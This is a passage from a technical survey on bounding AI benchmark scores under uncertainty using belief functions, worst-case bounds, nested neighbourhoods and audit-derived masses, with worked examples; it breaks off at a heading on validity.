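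Testing a panel against known answers makes it informative. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) that labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not. Experts had found 65% of the responses to be toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of all the responses. It flagged 79.5% of the toxic ones and correctly labelled 87.1% of the others as not toxic. Putting these figures into the formula bounds the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%.

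| Information used | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|
| How many models flagged each response | 34.8% to 73.1% |
| Which models flagged each response | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| Which models flagged each response, with a margin for error in their measured accuracy | 46.8% to 74.4% |

GPT-4's results alone give the bounds in the second row, so adding the other two models did not narrow them. Keeping only the number of votes nearly doubles the width of the bounds, because it mixes GPT-4's votes with those of Claude-2, which flagged only 34.5% of the toxic responses. Evaluators should use the third row's method, though Chen and colleagues note that a fully honest analysis would measure accuracy on separate data. For another 28,194 responses, only the vote counts were available, and the bounds were 55.4% to 100%. Those bounds assume that the models were as accurate on the new responses as on the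 1,000, which is less certain because the models flagged a much larger share of the new responses. An evaluator who uses a panel should therefore store every grader's vote on every item and have people check a random sample of items from the benchmark itself.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Error rates only make sense if each item has a right answer. Anahtarci notes that a grader can be accurate on average and still provide no information on the items where two readings of the instructions differ. For those items, the evaluator first has to find out that more than one rating is defensible, which ordinary grading forms often don't show.

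*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) compares two ways of asking for a rating. A forced-choice form makes the rater pick "yes" or "no". A response-set form lets the rater select every option they consider reasonable, so the possible replies are {yes}, {no} and {yes, no}. Suppose six out of ten raters think an answer could reasonably pass or fail, but choose "fail" when they have to pick one, and the other four accept only "fail". All ten forced-choice ratings would be "fail", so an evaluator would record {fail} even though six raters also considered "pass" reasonable.

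This affects the choice of grader as well as the score. In an experiment with five commercial models that rated comments for toxicity, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation methods selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected after accounting for ambiguous items. Response sets can also contain mistakes, since a tired rater may overlook a reasonable option. Guerdan and colleagues therefore distinguish the set a rater gives from the set the rater would consistently endorse after careful thought. Still, asking for response sets is probably the cheapest improvement for an evaluator who already pays people to grade, because the replies are already in the form a mass function requires.

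Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three human coders classify political texts from 14 published studies to find ambiguous items. In the studies where the human coders agreed more, the models' average agreement with one coder was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed, but 0.66 where those two disagreed. Much of what looks like model error may therefore be ambiguity in the text or the instructions. Clearer instructions removed some of this ambiguity. In one study, they raised agreement among the human coders from 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

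For the ambiguity that remains, Nakamura and colleagues propose "ambiguity-aware bounds", which code every ambiguous text as 0 for the lower bound and as 1 for the upper bound. These are the belief and plausibility from the start of this section, with a mass of 1/N for each of N texts. Their main addition is a way to estimate the bounds without having people read everything:

1. Several models label all the items, and strong disagreement among them flags an item as possibly ambiguous.
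2. People read a random sample and decide which items really are ambiguous.
3. The evaluator corrects the flagged share by the difference between the people's count and the models' count in that sample.

For example, suppose the models flag 8% of 5,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, they flag 16, while people find 25 ambiguous. The correction is 9/200, or 4.5 percentage points, which raises the estimated ambiguous share to 12.5%. The bounds are therefore 12.5 points wide. This method avoids the problem Chen and colleagues identified because it uses the models' disagreement only to direct attention to answers, and people decide which ones are ambiguous.

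Calling a clear item ambiguous only makes the bounds wider, but overlooking an ambiguous item can make them too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise treating an item as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative can't be ruled out. They also reject averaging the raters' choices. Giving half a pass to an item that splits the raters evenly introduces a new quantity, which depends on how much weight each reading gets.

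The labels chosen for ambiguous items can change a study's conclusion. Nakamura and colleagues re-examined a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat at the United Nations, and judged 24 of 200 speech segments to be ambiguous. Different defensible labels for such segments could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Two standard analyses that gave every segment one label produced much narrower ranges, which did not show that the sign could reverse.

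### Comparing two models on the same unresolved items

Suppose all 20 unresolved items in the invented example are disputes about the answer key, and a second model, B, attempted the same tasks. Of the 180 resolved tasks, the original model, A, passed 118 and B passed 110. The bounds are 59% to 69% for A and 55% to 65% for B. Subtracting B's interval from A's suggests that A could be anywhere from 6 percentage points behind (59 − 65) to 14 ahead (69 − 55).

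Most of those differences are impossible because both models must be scored against the same answer key. Getting A's lowest score and B's highest would mean settling every dispute against A and in favour of B, even where they gave the same answer. Say they gave the same answer on 16 of the 20 disputed items. Both models pass or both fail each of these, so the 16 items don't affect the difference. On the other 4, the models gave different candidate answers, exactly one of which is right, so each item raises or lowers the difference by one task. A's lead is therefore 8 tasks plus or minus 4, or between 2 and 6 percentage points. A is ahead on this benchmark however the disputes are settled, although the separate intervals overlap.

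The belief-function frame for comparing A and B consists of four joint results: both pass, both fail, only A passes, and only B passes. The evaluator assigns each task a set of these results.

| What is unresolved | Set of joint results | Effect on A's lead, in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The key, and both models gave the same answer | {both pass, both fail} | 0 |
| The key, and each model gave one of two candidates, exactly one of which is right | {only A passes, only B passes} | −1 or +1 |
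| B's run crashed, and A passed | {both pass, only A passes} | 0 or +1 |
| Both runs crashed separately | All four | −1, 0 or +1 |

Subtracting the separate intervals gives the right answer if all the unresolved results are missing runs, because one model's lost result places no restriction on the other's. The third row shows what an evaluator loses by dropping incomplete pairs. *Async-RBench* compares two ways of running an agent and includes only pairs with valid scores for both, which is simple and avoids recording zeros for missing scores. But dropping a pair in which A passed and B's run crashed discards the information that the task can't count against A.

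A disputed scoring rule must be settled the same way for every task and both models. If nobody has decided whether half marks count as a pass, the evaluator should calculate the difference between the models' scores twice, once counting half marks as a pass throughout and once counting them as a fail, instead of choosing the most favourable rule for each task.

Worst-case bounds can be more informative for comparisons of AI models than for medical trials. Each patient in a trial usually receives only one treatment, so the result of the other is missing, and the survey shows that worst-case bounds on the average effect must then include zero. Two models can attempt the same tasks, so the bounds on their difference can exclude zero, as they do for A and B, but this requires knowing which items are in dispute. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of the database-query benchmark BIRD, estimates an error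 rate of 37% and finds that no comparison between the top system and any of the next 20 reaches the audit's 95% threshold.

### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A common objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. A range that extends to 69% seems to give the same weight to likely outcomes and to the model passing all 20 unresolved items, which nobody seriously expects. The objection is fair about the ends of the range. The bounds show the extremes, not a best guess, and an evaluator with a defensible assumption about r should report the narrower range next to them.

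The width of the range equals the mass on {pass, fail}, which is the share of tasks that are unresolved. Settling any one of the 20 items therefore narrows the range by half a percentage point, whether it turns out to be a pass or a fail, and the evaluator can weigh that gain against the effort before deciding to check it. They may not need to check every item. The claim "at least 60%" requires 120 passes, so a reviewer can stop after finding two more. Finding nine fails is enough to refute "at least 65%", which requires 130 passes.

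When a full review costs too much, a reviewer can check a random sample of the unresolved items instead. For experiments that lose track of some participants, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, propose following up a sample of the missing cases and applying worst-case bounds only to those still missing after the follow-up. Say a reviewer picks 10 of the 20 items at random and finds 3 passes, 5 fails and 2 that nobody can settle. The pass rate in the sample is between 30% and 50%, which suggests 6 to 10 passes among the 20 and a score of 62% to 64%. Without extrapolating from the sample, the bounds would be 60.5% to 66.5%. The narrower range has some sampling error, but it doesn't depend on a guess about why the results went missing.

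In practice, the width of the bounds varies widely. In *Beyond Consensus*, the model graders failed to label 9.7% of the outputs, so the bounds on any pass rate from those labels would be 9.7 percentage points wide. *Benchmarks as Software* filtered out infrastructure failures that would add about 27 points to the bounds on the share of all trials that pass. Bounds that wide can't be used to rank similar agents, and the remedy is to rerun the trials. Narrowing the bounds without rerunning them would require an assumption about more than a quarter of the data.

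Bounds that are too narrow are a more serious risk than bounds that are too wide, because readers can see excessive width. Bounds can be too narrow when the evaluator's list of unresolved items is incomplete. If nobody notices that a task's answer key is wrong, the task's full 1/200 goes to {pass} or {fail}, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. The evaluator should therefore also check a random sample of the 180 apparently settled tasks. One wrong result in a sample of 30 would suggest about 6 among the 180, enough to move the score by up to 3 points.

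## Building neighbourhoods around the observed result

Worst-case bounds require a list of unresolved items. After the hand review in the invented example, that list is empty because all 200 tasks have a grade, and 124 of them are passes. The evaluator may still suspect that some grades are wrong without knowing which. They can express this doubt by asking how far the pass count would move if experts re-graded every attempt, then putting mass on the set of counts within a certain distance of 124. That set is a neighbourhood of the observed result.

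### From polls to benchmarks

The construction comes from research on elections. Strategic voters sometimes abandon their favourite candidate because they judge from a poll that their vote would do more good for another, and whether they should depends on how far off the poll might be. In an earlier model by Reshef Meir, a voter picks a distance r and treats every result within r of the poll as possible, without ranking those results. In *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, Henri Surugue and Sébastien Destercke let the voter use several distances at once and give each resulting set its own mass.

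Their smallest example has three voters and a poll result of (0, 2, 1), the votes for candidates a, b and c. One changed vote can turn this into (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (0, 3, 0), though the paper's list omits (0, 3, 0), apparently by mistake. A second changed vote adds results such as (2, 0, 1). The voter puts one mass on the poll result, another on the set of results within one changed vote, and a third on the set within two. The masses never increase with distance, since results closer to the poll are supposed to be more plausible.

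A larger example has 30 voters and masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three neighbourhoods, each inside the next. A belief function with nested focal sets like these is a necessity measure. Surugue and Destercke also try the same masses on the innermost neighbourhood and the two rings around it. Each ring holds the results that are in one neighbourhood but not in the next smaller one, so the three sets don't overlap. A belief function whose focal sets form a partition is an inner measure.

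Surugue and Destercke write only about elections, and no published AI evaluation seems to use their construction, so the benchmark version below is a new proposal. The closest earlier work is probably by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who start from a set of prior distributions for a language model's reliability and obtain a range of conclusions from the same test results. Their imprecision comes from not knowing which prior to use, whereas a neighbourhood represents doubt about the results themselves.

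A pass/fail benchmark resembles a poll with two candidates. A corrected grade moves one attempt from "fail" to "pass" or back, just as a changed vote moves from one candidate to the other, and the total stays at 200. Let r be the most that the count of passes could change on re-grading. Each corrected grade changes the count by one, but opposite corrections cancel. If five fails become passes and five passes become fails, ten grades change but the count stays at 124. A limit on the number of wrong grades therefore also limits r, though often loosely.

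### Nested neighbourhoods for 124 passes

Suppose the evaluator uses three distances, with the masses from the 30-voter example.

| Largest change in the count (r) | Passes | Score | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122 to 126 | 61% to 63% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 118 to 130 | 59% to 65% | 0.3 |
| 12 | 112 to 136 | 56% to 68% | 0.2 |

The mass of 0.3 supports the statement that re-grading would change the count by at most 6. That statement is compatible with no change at all and doesn't imply a change of more than 2.

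The claim "the score is at least 60%" means at least 120 passes. Only the innermost set lies wholly inside this claim, because the other two extend down to 118 and 112. All three sets overlap it, so its belief interval is [0.5, 1]. The claim "at least 64%" means at least 128 passes. No set lies wholly inside it, but the two larger sets overlap it, so its belief interval is [0, 0.5].

The same masses also bound the average score that a compatible probability distribution can have. Putting each mass on the lowest count in its set gives the smallest average, and putting it on the highest count gives the largest:

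0.5 × 122 + 0.3 × 118 + 0.2 × 112 = 118.8 passes, or 59.4%,

0.5 × 126 + 0.3 × 130 + 0.2 × 136 = 129.2 passes, or 64.6%.

All of these figures can be calculated more quickly by treating the three masses as a probability distribution for r. For any d above 0, the belief in "at least 124 − d passes" is the probability that r is d or less, and the plausibility of "at least 124 + d passes" is the probability that r is d or more. The average of r is 5.2, so the bounds on the average number of passes are 124 − 5.2 = 118.8 and 124 + 5.2 = 129.2.

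The claim "the score is at least 62%" gets the interval [0, 1], which may look odd because 62% is the observed score. Every neighbourhood includes counts below 124, so none lies entirely inside the claim. An evaluator who thinks there is a good chance that re-grading would change nothing should put some mass on 124 alone, as the voter does with the poll result in the three-voter example.

### The same masses on rings

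On the rings, the mass of 0.5 stays on counts from 122 to 126. The 0.3 moves to 118 to 121 and 127 to 130, and the 0.2 moves to 112 to 117 and 131 to 136. The intervals are still [0.5, 1] for "at least 60%" and [0, 0.5] for "at least 64%", and the average still lies between 59.4% and 64.6%.

This agreement holds for every one-sided threshold. Each neighbourhood runs from 124 − r to 124 + r. Making it into a ring removes the next smaller neighbourhood from its middle but keeps both end counts. For any claim of the form "at least t passes", a set lies inside the claim if its lowest count is t or more, and overlaps the claim if its highest count is t or more. A ring has the same lowest count, highest count and mass as its neighbourhood, so using rings changes neither the belief nor the plausibility. The argument for "at most t" is the same with the ends exchanged, and the bounds on the average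 also depend only on the ends.

Threshold claims alone therefore can't show which focal sets an evaluator used, whether or not those sets are rings. Joslyn (2004), in *GIT Analysis of the Crushable Foam Experiment and Simulations*, makes the general point about p-boxes, which are pairs of curves that give the lower and upper probability of every claim of the form "below t". Masses on intervals determine a single p-box, but many assignments of mass can produce the same one. For example, a mass of 0.5 on each of 120 to 126 and 122 to 128 gives the same threshold results as 0.5 on each of 120 to 128 and 122 to 126.

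The two versions disagree about how far the count is from 124.

| Claim about the count after re-grading | Nested sets | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| At least 120 | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| At least 128 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| Within 118 to 130 | [0.8, 1] | [0.8, 0.8] |
| Outside 118 to 130 | [0, 0.2] | [0.2, 0.2] |

The chance that the count is within 6 of the observed result is at least 80% with nested sets and exactly 80% with rings. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* describes the nested case as a collection of nested sets with lower bounds on their probabilities. It also describes a more general model that adds upper bounds. The rings are the extreme case of that model, where the two bounds are equal.

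Rings therefore imply much more than nested sets do. They imply a 50% probability that the count is wrong by at least 3, which an evaluator may not have meant. The nested sets allow the possibility that the observed count of 124 is certainly right, because all three contain 124 and the mass on each could be assigned entirely to it. Schollmeyer (2015), in *On the Number and Characterization of the Extreme Points of the Core*, notes that every necessity measure is compatible with at least one distribution that puts all the probability on a single answer.

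### Scores near the ceiling

The difference between neighbourhoods and rings affects threshold claims when a model gets nearly everything right. Suppose it passes 198 of the 200 tasks, with the same distances and masses as before. The neighbourhoods can't extend above 200, so they are 196 to 200, 192 to 200 and 186 to 200. The corresponding rings are 196 to 200, 192 to 195 and 186 to 191.

The claim "at least 196" now gets [0.5, 1] from the nested sets but [0.5, 0.5] from the rings. The proof no longer applies because removing a smaller neighbourhood from a larger one also removes the larger one's top end. The highest possible average score is 100% for the nested sets and 98.35% for the rings, while the lowest is 96.4% for both.

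The rings turn doubt about the grading into evidence against the model. A score of 198 can only change by 3 or more in the downward direction, so the masses of 0.3 and 0.2 on the outer rings become a 50% probability that the score is too high. That would be a strange conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on TheoPhysEval, since every correction Chandra and colleagues made to its initial grades was in its favour. Nested sets are safer near a ceiling unless the evaluator has evidence that large downward changes happen.

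### How nested sets limit what a belief function can express

For nested focal sets, the belief in two claims together equals the smaller of the two separate beliefs:

Bel(A and B) = min(Bel(A), Bel(B)).

This holds because the focal sets are nested, so if one lies inside claim A, all the smaller ones do too. When the focal sets are listed from smallest to largest, those inside A are therefore the first few, and the same is true of B. The sets inside both claims are the shorter of these two runs. In the example, "at least 120" has belief 0.5 and "at most 130" has belief 0.8, so "from 120 to 130" has belief 0.5. Schollmeyer defines a necessity measure by this rule and treats nested focal sets as an equivalent description.

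A claim and its denial can't both be true, so the belief in both together is 0. By the rule, at least one of them has belief 0. If the claim has positive belief, its denial has belief 0, so the claim's plausibility is 1. Every belief interval from nested sets therefore has a lower end of 0 or an upper end of 1. For example, the interval for "at least 60%" is [0.5, 1], and the interval for "at least 64%" is [0, 0.5].

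A claim must also hold throughout the innermost set to have any belief. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026), a paper on statistical inference with nested sets, calls the answers with plausibility 1 the core and notes that a claim has belief 0 unless it contains the whole core. In the example, the core is 122 to 126. Making it even slightly too wide can reduce the belief in a claim to 0 even though the evidence supports that claim.

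Nested sets also can't represent evidence for conflicting answers. The log-reading script in the opening example put mass 0.5 on {middle} and 0.1 on {high}, because it might have swapped the labels. Those sets share no answer, so neither contains the other. An evaluator with such evidence should keep the original focal sets, since forcing them into neighbourhoods would hide the conflict.

### Partitions and capability bands

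A partition, by contrast, divides the frame into cells that have exact probabilities, and any claim made up of whole cells has an exact probability too. For a claim that cuts through a cell, the masses give only bounds. Mathematicians call the lower bound the claim's inner measure, which is the highest probability of any union of cells that fits inside the claim. It equals the sum of the masses of the cells inside the claim, which is also how belief is calculated. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern connected inner measures to belief functions.

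This approach suits evaluations that sort models into capability bands. Suppose earlier audits give an evaluator probabilities for the band in which experts would place a model after re-grading, but not for its exact score. With the bands from the first example, these probabilities might be 0.2 for "low" (below 60%), 0.7 for "middle" (from 60% up to 65%) and 0.1 for "high" (65% or more). The claim "at least 60%" covers exactly the middle and high bands, so its probability is 0.8. The claim "at least 62%" includes only part of the middle band, so its probability is known only to lie in [0.1, 0.8]. The wide interval usefully shows that the audits give no information about where scores fall within a band.

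Rings are a less natural partition for this purpose. One ring in the example contains the results of 118 and 130 passes, which are on opposite sides of both the 60% threshold and the observed score, and few evaluators would want to put them in the same capability band.

Fagin and Halpern claimed that belief functions and inner measures are essentially the same, and exactly the same when the numbers apply to logical formulas instead of sets. Voorbraak's *Belief functions and inner measures* (1992) showed that, on sets, only some belief functions are inner measures of a probability on the same frame. The belief function built from the nested neighbourhoods isn't one of them, because the neighbourhoods overlap.

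Getting the rest requires a finer frame. For the nested neighbourhoods, the evaluator could split the answer "124 passes" into three: "124 passes, and r is 2", "124 passes, and r is 6" and "124 passes, and r is 12". If the evaluator does this for every count, the three focal sets no longer overlap, and belief in any claim about the count stays the same. Voorbraak argues that the way Fagin and Halpern assign numbers to formulas hides this step. The step matters because the finer frame gives exact probabilities only for r, whereas a partition of the counts gives them for statements about the count itself.

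### Getting masses from re-grading audits

The masses so far are invented. Surugue and Destercke also choose theirs for illustration and leave estimating such values from real elections to future empirical studies. An evaluator who wants better masses can start with past audits in which experts re-graded similar benchmarks.

The form of the audit records should decide the form of the focal sets. Suppose there are 20 past audits:

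- If 10 audits show that the count was off by at most 2, another 6 show only that it was off by at most 6, and the last 4 only that it was off by at most 12, the records are upper limits. They justify the nested sets.
- If the experts finished every audit and found a change of 0 to 2 passes in 10 benchmarks, 3 to 6 in another 6, and 7 to 12 in the last 4, the sizes of the changes are known. These records justify the rings.
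- If the records also show the direction of each change, the evaluator should use it. A ring would discard that information.

The direction in which re-grading could move the count can matter more than the distance. If the evaluator had good evidence that re-grading only raises the count, the nested sets would be 124 to 126, 124 to 130 and 124 to 136. The belief-plausibility interval for the claim "at least 60%" would then be [1, 1] instead of [0.5, 1], with the same masses and distances.

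Audits often can't provide that evidence, because the experts check only fails. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six physics benchmarks. On four of them, the experts reviewed only questions where every audited attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had received a fail. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they audited 152 cases and attributed 148 to faults in the grader or the benchmark and four to the model. This is strong evidence that fails on these benchmarks were unreliable, but it provides no evidence about the passes.

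*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reports an audit of 40 of its 380 multiple-choice questions. Reviewers checked the 20 that the fewest models answered correctly and the 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. Either group could contain faulty answer keys. But because the questions were chosen from the extremes rather than at random, their error rate can't supply the masses for the other 340. The reviewers also came from the consortium that wrote the questions and may have known who wrote which ones. A random sample of passes and fails, checked by outsiders, would be a better source for the masses.

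An evaluator should also check what an audit changed before converting its results into distances. In the physics study, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained after the review. That is about 96 passes before and 91 after, so the score rose because there were fewer questions.

On PHYBench, another of the six, the score rose from 26.5% of 100 questions to 90.2% of 87, or from about 27 passes to 79. The grader was at fault in most of the cases the experts reviewed. In one, the model's answer for the tension in a rope was P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave no credit.

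*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks on applying written policies, separates these kinds of repair. If only the answer key or the grader changes, the evaluator can rescore the old responses. Restoring missing text to a question requires new responses, and excluding a question changes the population under evaluation. Only rescoring fits the invented benchmark's definition of r. The other two repairs change the test, so their effects on the score can't be treated as distances from 124 out of 200.

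Dropped questions have a partial analogue in the voting model. For their results on repeated voting, Surugue and Destercke use a distance that counts votes added or removed. The total can therefore change by one, which they interpret as a voter abstaining. An evaluator could likewise define a neighbourhood that includes results with a few tasks removed, but would then have to track both the number of passes and the number of tasks, because a score of 62% could come from 124 out of 200 or 93 out of 150.

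### Getting masses from repeated runs

Repeated runs show how much the score varies when the model attempts the same tasks again, whereas re-grading keeps the original attempts. Masses from repeated runs therefore suit a claim such as "the model's average score on these 200 tasks is at least 60%". Repeated runs can't show that the original grades were right, because a wrong answer key can produce the same wrong grade every time.

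In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness in the model's output.

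With 200 similar tasks instead of 500, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become about 2.4 points, or nearly 5 passes. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly 40% of runs would fall within 2 passes of the average, 43% would be 3 to 6 away, and 16% would be 7 to 12 away. Unlike the masses in the voting model, these shares don't decrease at every step away from the average. Surugue and Destercke need decreasing masses for their theorems about when voters stop changing their votes, but an evaluator has no such reason to impose that pattern on the data.

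A distance that suits one agent may not suit another. In the three rounds of *Accelerate Bench*, Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, while Hy3 stayed between 11.2% and 12.2%. A small distance is justified for a very stable agent. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks at low effort. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and never on the other six. Every run therefore had 42 to 44 passes, and a neighbourhood of distance 2 around any run would contain all the others.

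A benchmark's score is usually more stable than its individual task results. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, compares one model's first attempts under two set-ups that differ only in what happens after a failure. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. If those changes were independent and equally likely in both directions, most would cancel out, and the number of passes would typically change by about 11, or 1.1 percentage points. But in four of the five projects with the largest differences, one run passed nothing, so the changes within each of these projects all went in the same direction and could not cancel each other out.

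*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also reports a stable total despite unstable individual results. Over five runs of the model GLM-5.1, 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others, but the overall quality index, which also includes other measures, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Setting r to the number of unstable test points would therefore produce neighbourhoods far wider than the variation in the index justifies. For a claim about the total, evaluators should base r on the change in the total and use the list of unstable test points to decide where to add runs.

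### Getting masses from judgement

Without audits or repeated runs, the evaluator may have to ask an experienced grader. Graders can answer questions about distance more easily than they can invent masses, so the evaluator can ask how sure the grader is that re-grading would move the count by at most 2, at most 6 and at most 12. Subtracting each answer from the next gives the masses, so answers of 50%, 80% and 100% give masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The evaluator should then ask whether 80% means "at least 80%" or "80%, and a 20% chance that it's further away", and use nested sets for the first meaning or rings for the second.

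The result is still an opinion, even if the grader is skilled. Masses given without a stated source are also opinions, and so is the interval [0.5, 1] derived from them. Past data leaves uncertainty too. If 10 of 20 audits found a change of at most 2, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 27% to 73%, assuming the 20 benchmarks are a random sample of relevant ones. That is reason enough to try other masses before relying on the answer.

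### How the answer changes with the masses and distances

The table varies one choice at a time for the nested sets around 124 passes.

| Distances | Masses | At least 60% | At least 64% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 12 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 59.4% to 64.6% |
| 2, 6, 12 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | [0.7, 1] | [0, 0.3] | 60.1% to 63.9% |
| 2, 6, 12 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | [0.2, 1] | [0, 0.8] | 57.9% to 66.1% |
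| 1, 3, 6 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | [0.8, 1] | [0, 0.2] | 60.7% to 63.3% |
| 2, 4, 12 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | [0.8, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 59.7% to 64.3% |
| 4, 6, 12 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | 58.9% to 65.1% |
| 5, 6, 12 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 58.65% to 65.35% |

Changing the masses moves the belief in "at least 60%" smoothly, because that belief is the mass on the innermost set. Changing a distance can make the belief jump. With an innermost distance of 4, the innermost set is 120 to 128 and the belief is 0.5. If the distance is 5, the set extends down to 119 and the belief drops to 0. This change of one task in 200 removes all support for the claim, but moves the bounds on the average score by only a quarter of a percentage point.

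The jump comes from using only three sets. An evaluator can reduce it by putting some mass on every distance from 0 to 12. With equal masses of 1/13, the belief in "at least 60%" is 5/13, or about 0.38, and moving the threshold by one task changes the belief by 1/13. But few evaluators have enough audits to estimate 13 masses. An evaluator who uses only three sets should at least choose the distances before checking which thresholds they would satisfy.

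The outermost distance needs the most caution. Every row gives belief 1 to the claim that re-grading would leave 112 to 136 passes. A change of 12 passes is 6 percentage points, and the PHYBench score rose by more than ten times as much when Ansari and colleagues corrected the grading and removed flawed questions. An evaluator who can't rule out a fault on that scale should put some mass on the whole range from 0 to 200. Moving 0.05 of the mass to that range from the outermost neighbourhood in the first row leaves the interval for "at least 60%" at [0.5, 1], but widens the bounds on the average score to 56.6% and 66.2%.

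## Adding sampling noise to the bounds

Even if every grade is right, 124 passes in 200 tasks leave the success rate uncertain. To estimate the rate, an evaluator needs a statistical model of how the count arises. The simplest one assumes that the tasks are a random sample and that the AI system has the same chance θ of passing each new task, independently of the others. The frame is then the set of all rates from 0% to 100%, and the number of passes follows a binomial distribution.

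Statisticians have several ways to turn such a count into a belief function. Three of them assign beliefs of 0.15, 0.69 and 0.44 to the claim that the success rate is at least 60%.

### Relative likelihood as plausibility

The first method, which Shafer introduced and Denœux later justified from a set of axioms, starts from the likelihood, the probability of the observed results at a given rate. For 124 passes and 76 fails it is proportional to θ¹²⁴(1 − θ)⁷⁶, which is highest at the observed 62%. Dividing by that highest value gives the relative likelihood R, and the method uses R as the plausibility of each rate. At 60%,

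R = (0.60/0.62)¹²⁴ × (0.40/0.38)⁷⁶ = 0.846.

The focal sets are intervals around 62%. Each level s between 0 and 1 has one interval, which contains all the rates with a relative likelihood of at least s, and the method spreads the mass evenly over the levels. An interval stays above 60% only when s is greater than 0.846, so the belief in "at least 60%" is 1 − 0.846 = 0.154. Its plausibility is 1 because every interval contains 62%.

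Denœux derives this rule from three requirements. The belief function should depend on the data only through the likelihood, give the usual Bayesian answer when there is a prior distribution, and otherwise commit to as little as possible. None of these requirements addresses how often the method would mislead someone who used it repeatedly.

### Dempster's random interval

Dempster's method models each task with a hidden number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model passes a task if that task's number is at most θ. If it passes 124 of the 200 tasks, exactly 124 of the hidden numbers are at or below θ, so θ lies between the 124th and 125th smallest. These two numbers are unknown, but their distribution follows from the uniform draws, and the random interval between them is the focal set.

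The belief in "at least 60%" is the probability that the whole interval lies at or above 0.6. This requires at most 123 of the 200 numbers to fall below 0.6, which has probability 0.692. The plausibility is the probability that at least part of the interval lies at or above 0.6. This requires at most 124 numbers to fall below 0.6, which has probability 0.741. The two differ by only 0.049, the probability that exactly 124 numbers fall below 0.6.

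As with the log-reading script in the opening example, the method assumes that the hidden numbers keep their original distribution after the results arrive.

### A calibrated contour

The third method comes from inferential models, a framework that the statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu introduced in 2013. In the version that Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, apply to binomial counts, relative likelihood only ranks the possible results. The plausibility of a rate is then the probability, if that rate were true, of a result that fits it no better than the observed one does:

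π(θ) = the probability, at rate θ, that R(X, θ) ≤ R(124, θ).

Here X is the count in an imagined repeat of the evaluation, and R(X, θ) is the relative likelihood of θ given that count. The function π is a possibility contour, so the plausibility of any claim is the highest value of π among the rates that satisfy it. The value π(θ) is also the p-value from a test of the rate θ.

At a rate of 60%, the expected count is 120. Counts of 124 or more fit this rate no better than the observed count of 124, and their total probability is 0.308. Counts of 115 or fewer also fit no better, and their total probability is 0.257. A count of 116 is excluded because it fits slightly better, with a relative likelihood of 0.847 against 0.846 for 124. The two probabilities sum to 0.565, and no rate below 60% has a higher value, so the claim "at least 60%" gets the interval [0.435, 1].

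The count of 116 is only just excluded from the sum, which affects the belief more than it should. If the claim were "at least 60.01%", 116 would be included and the belief would drop to 0.387. Such jumps happen because counts are whole numbers, so an evaluator shouldn't read much into the second decimal place.

### Why one data set gives three intervals

| Method | Interval for "at least 60%" | Source of the belief |
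|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood | [0.154, 1] | How much worse 60% fits than 62% does |
| Dempster's interval | [0.692, 0.741] | The distribution of the hidden numbers |
| Calibrated contour | [0.435, 1] | How often a rate of 60% would give a fit this poor |

The first and third methods rank the rates in the same order but use different scales. A relative likelihood of 0.846 means that the results are 0.846 times as likely if the true rate is 60% as they are if it is 62%. This ratio isn't a probability over repeated evaluations, but the calibrated contour converts it into one. With a single unknown rate and many tasks, 0.846 always becomes roughly 0.56.

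Dempster's belief, 1 − 0.308, subtracts only the probability of the high results, which would wrongly suggest a rate above 60%. The calibrated contour also includes the probability of the low results, which lowers the belief by another 0.257. Low results couldn't mislead anyone about "at least 60%", but they could about other claims, such as "at most 60%" or "not 60%". The calibrated belief is lower because it protects against misleading results for all of these claims at once.

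The methods also give different bounds for the prediction that the model will pass the next new task. Denœux's formulas give [0.617, 0.622] with Dempster's interval and [0.576, 0.662] with relative likelihood. Dempster's bounds are 124/201 and 125/201, so they leave very little imprecision after 200 tasks.

### Validity

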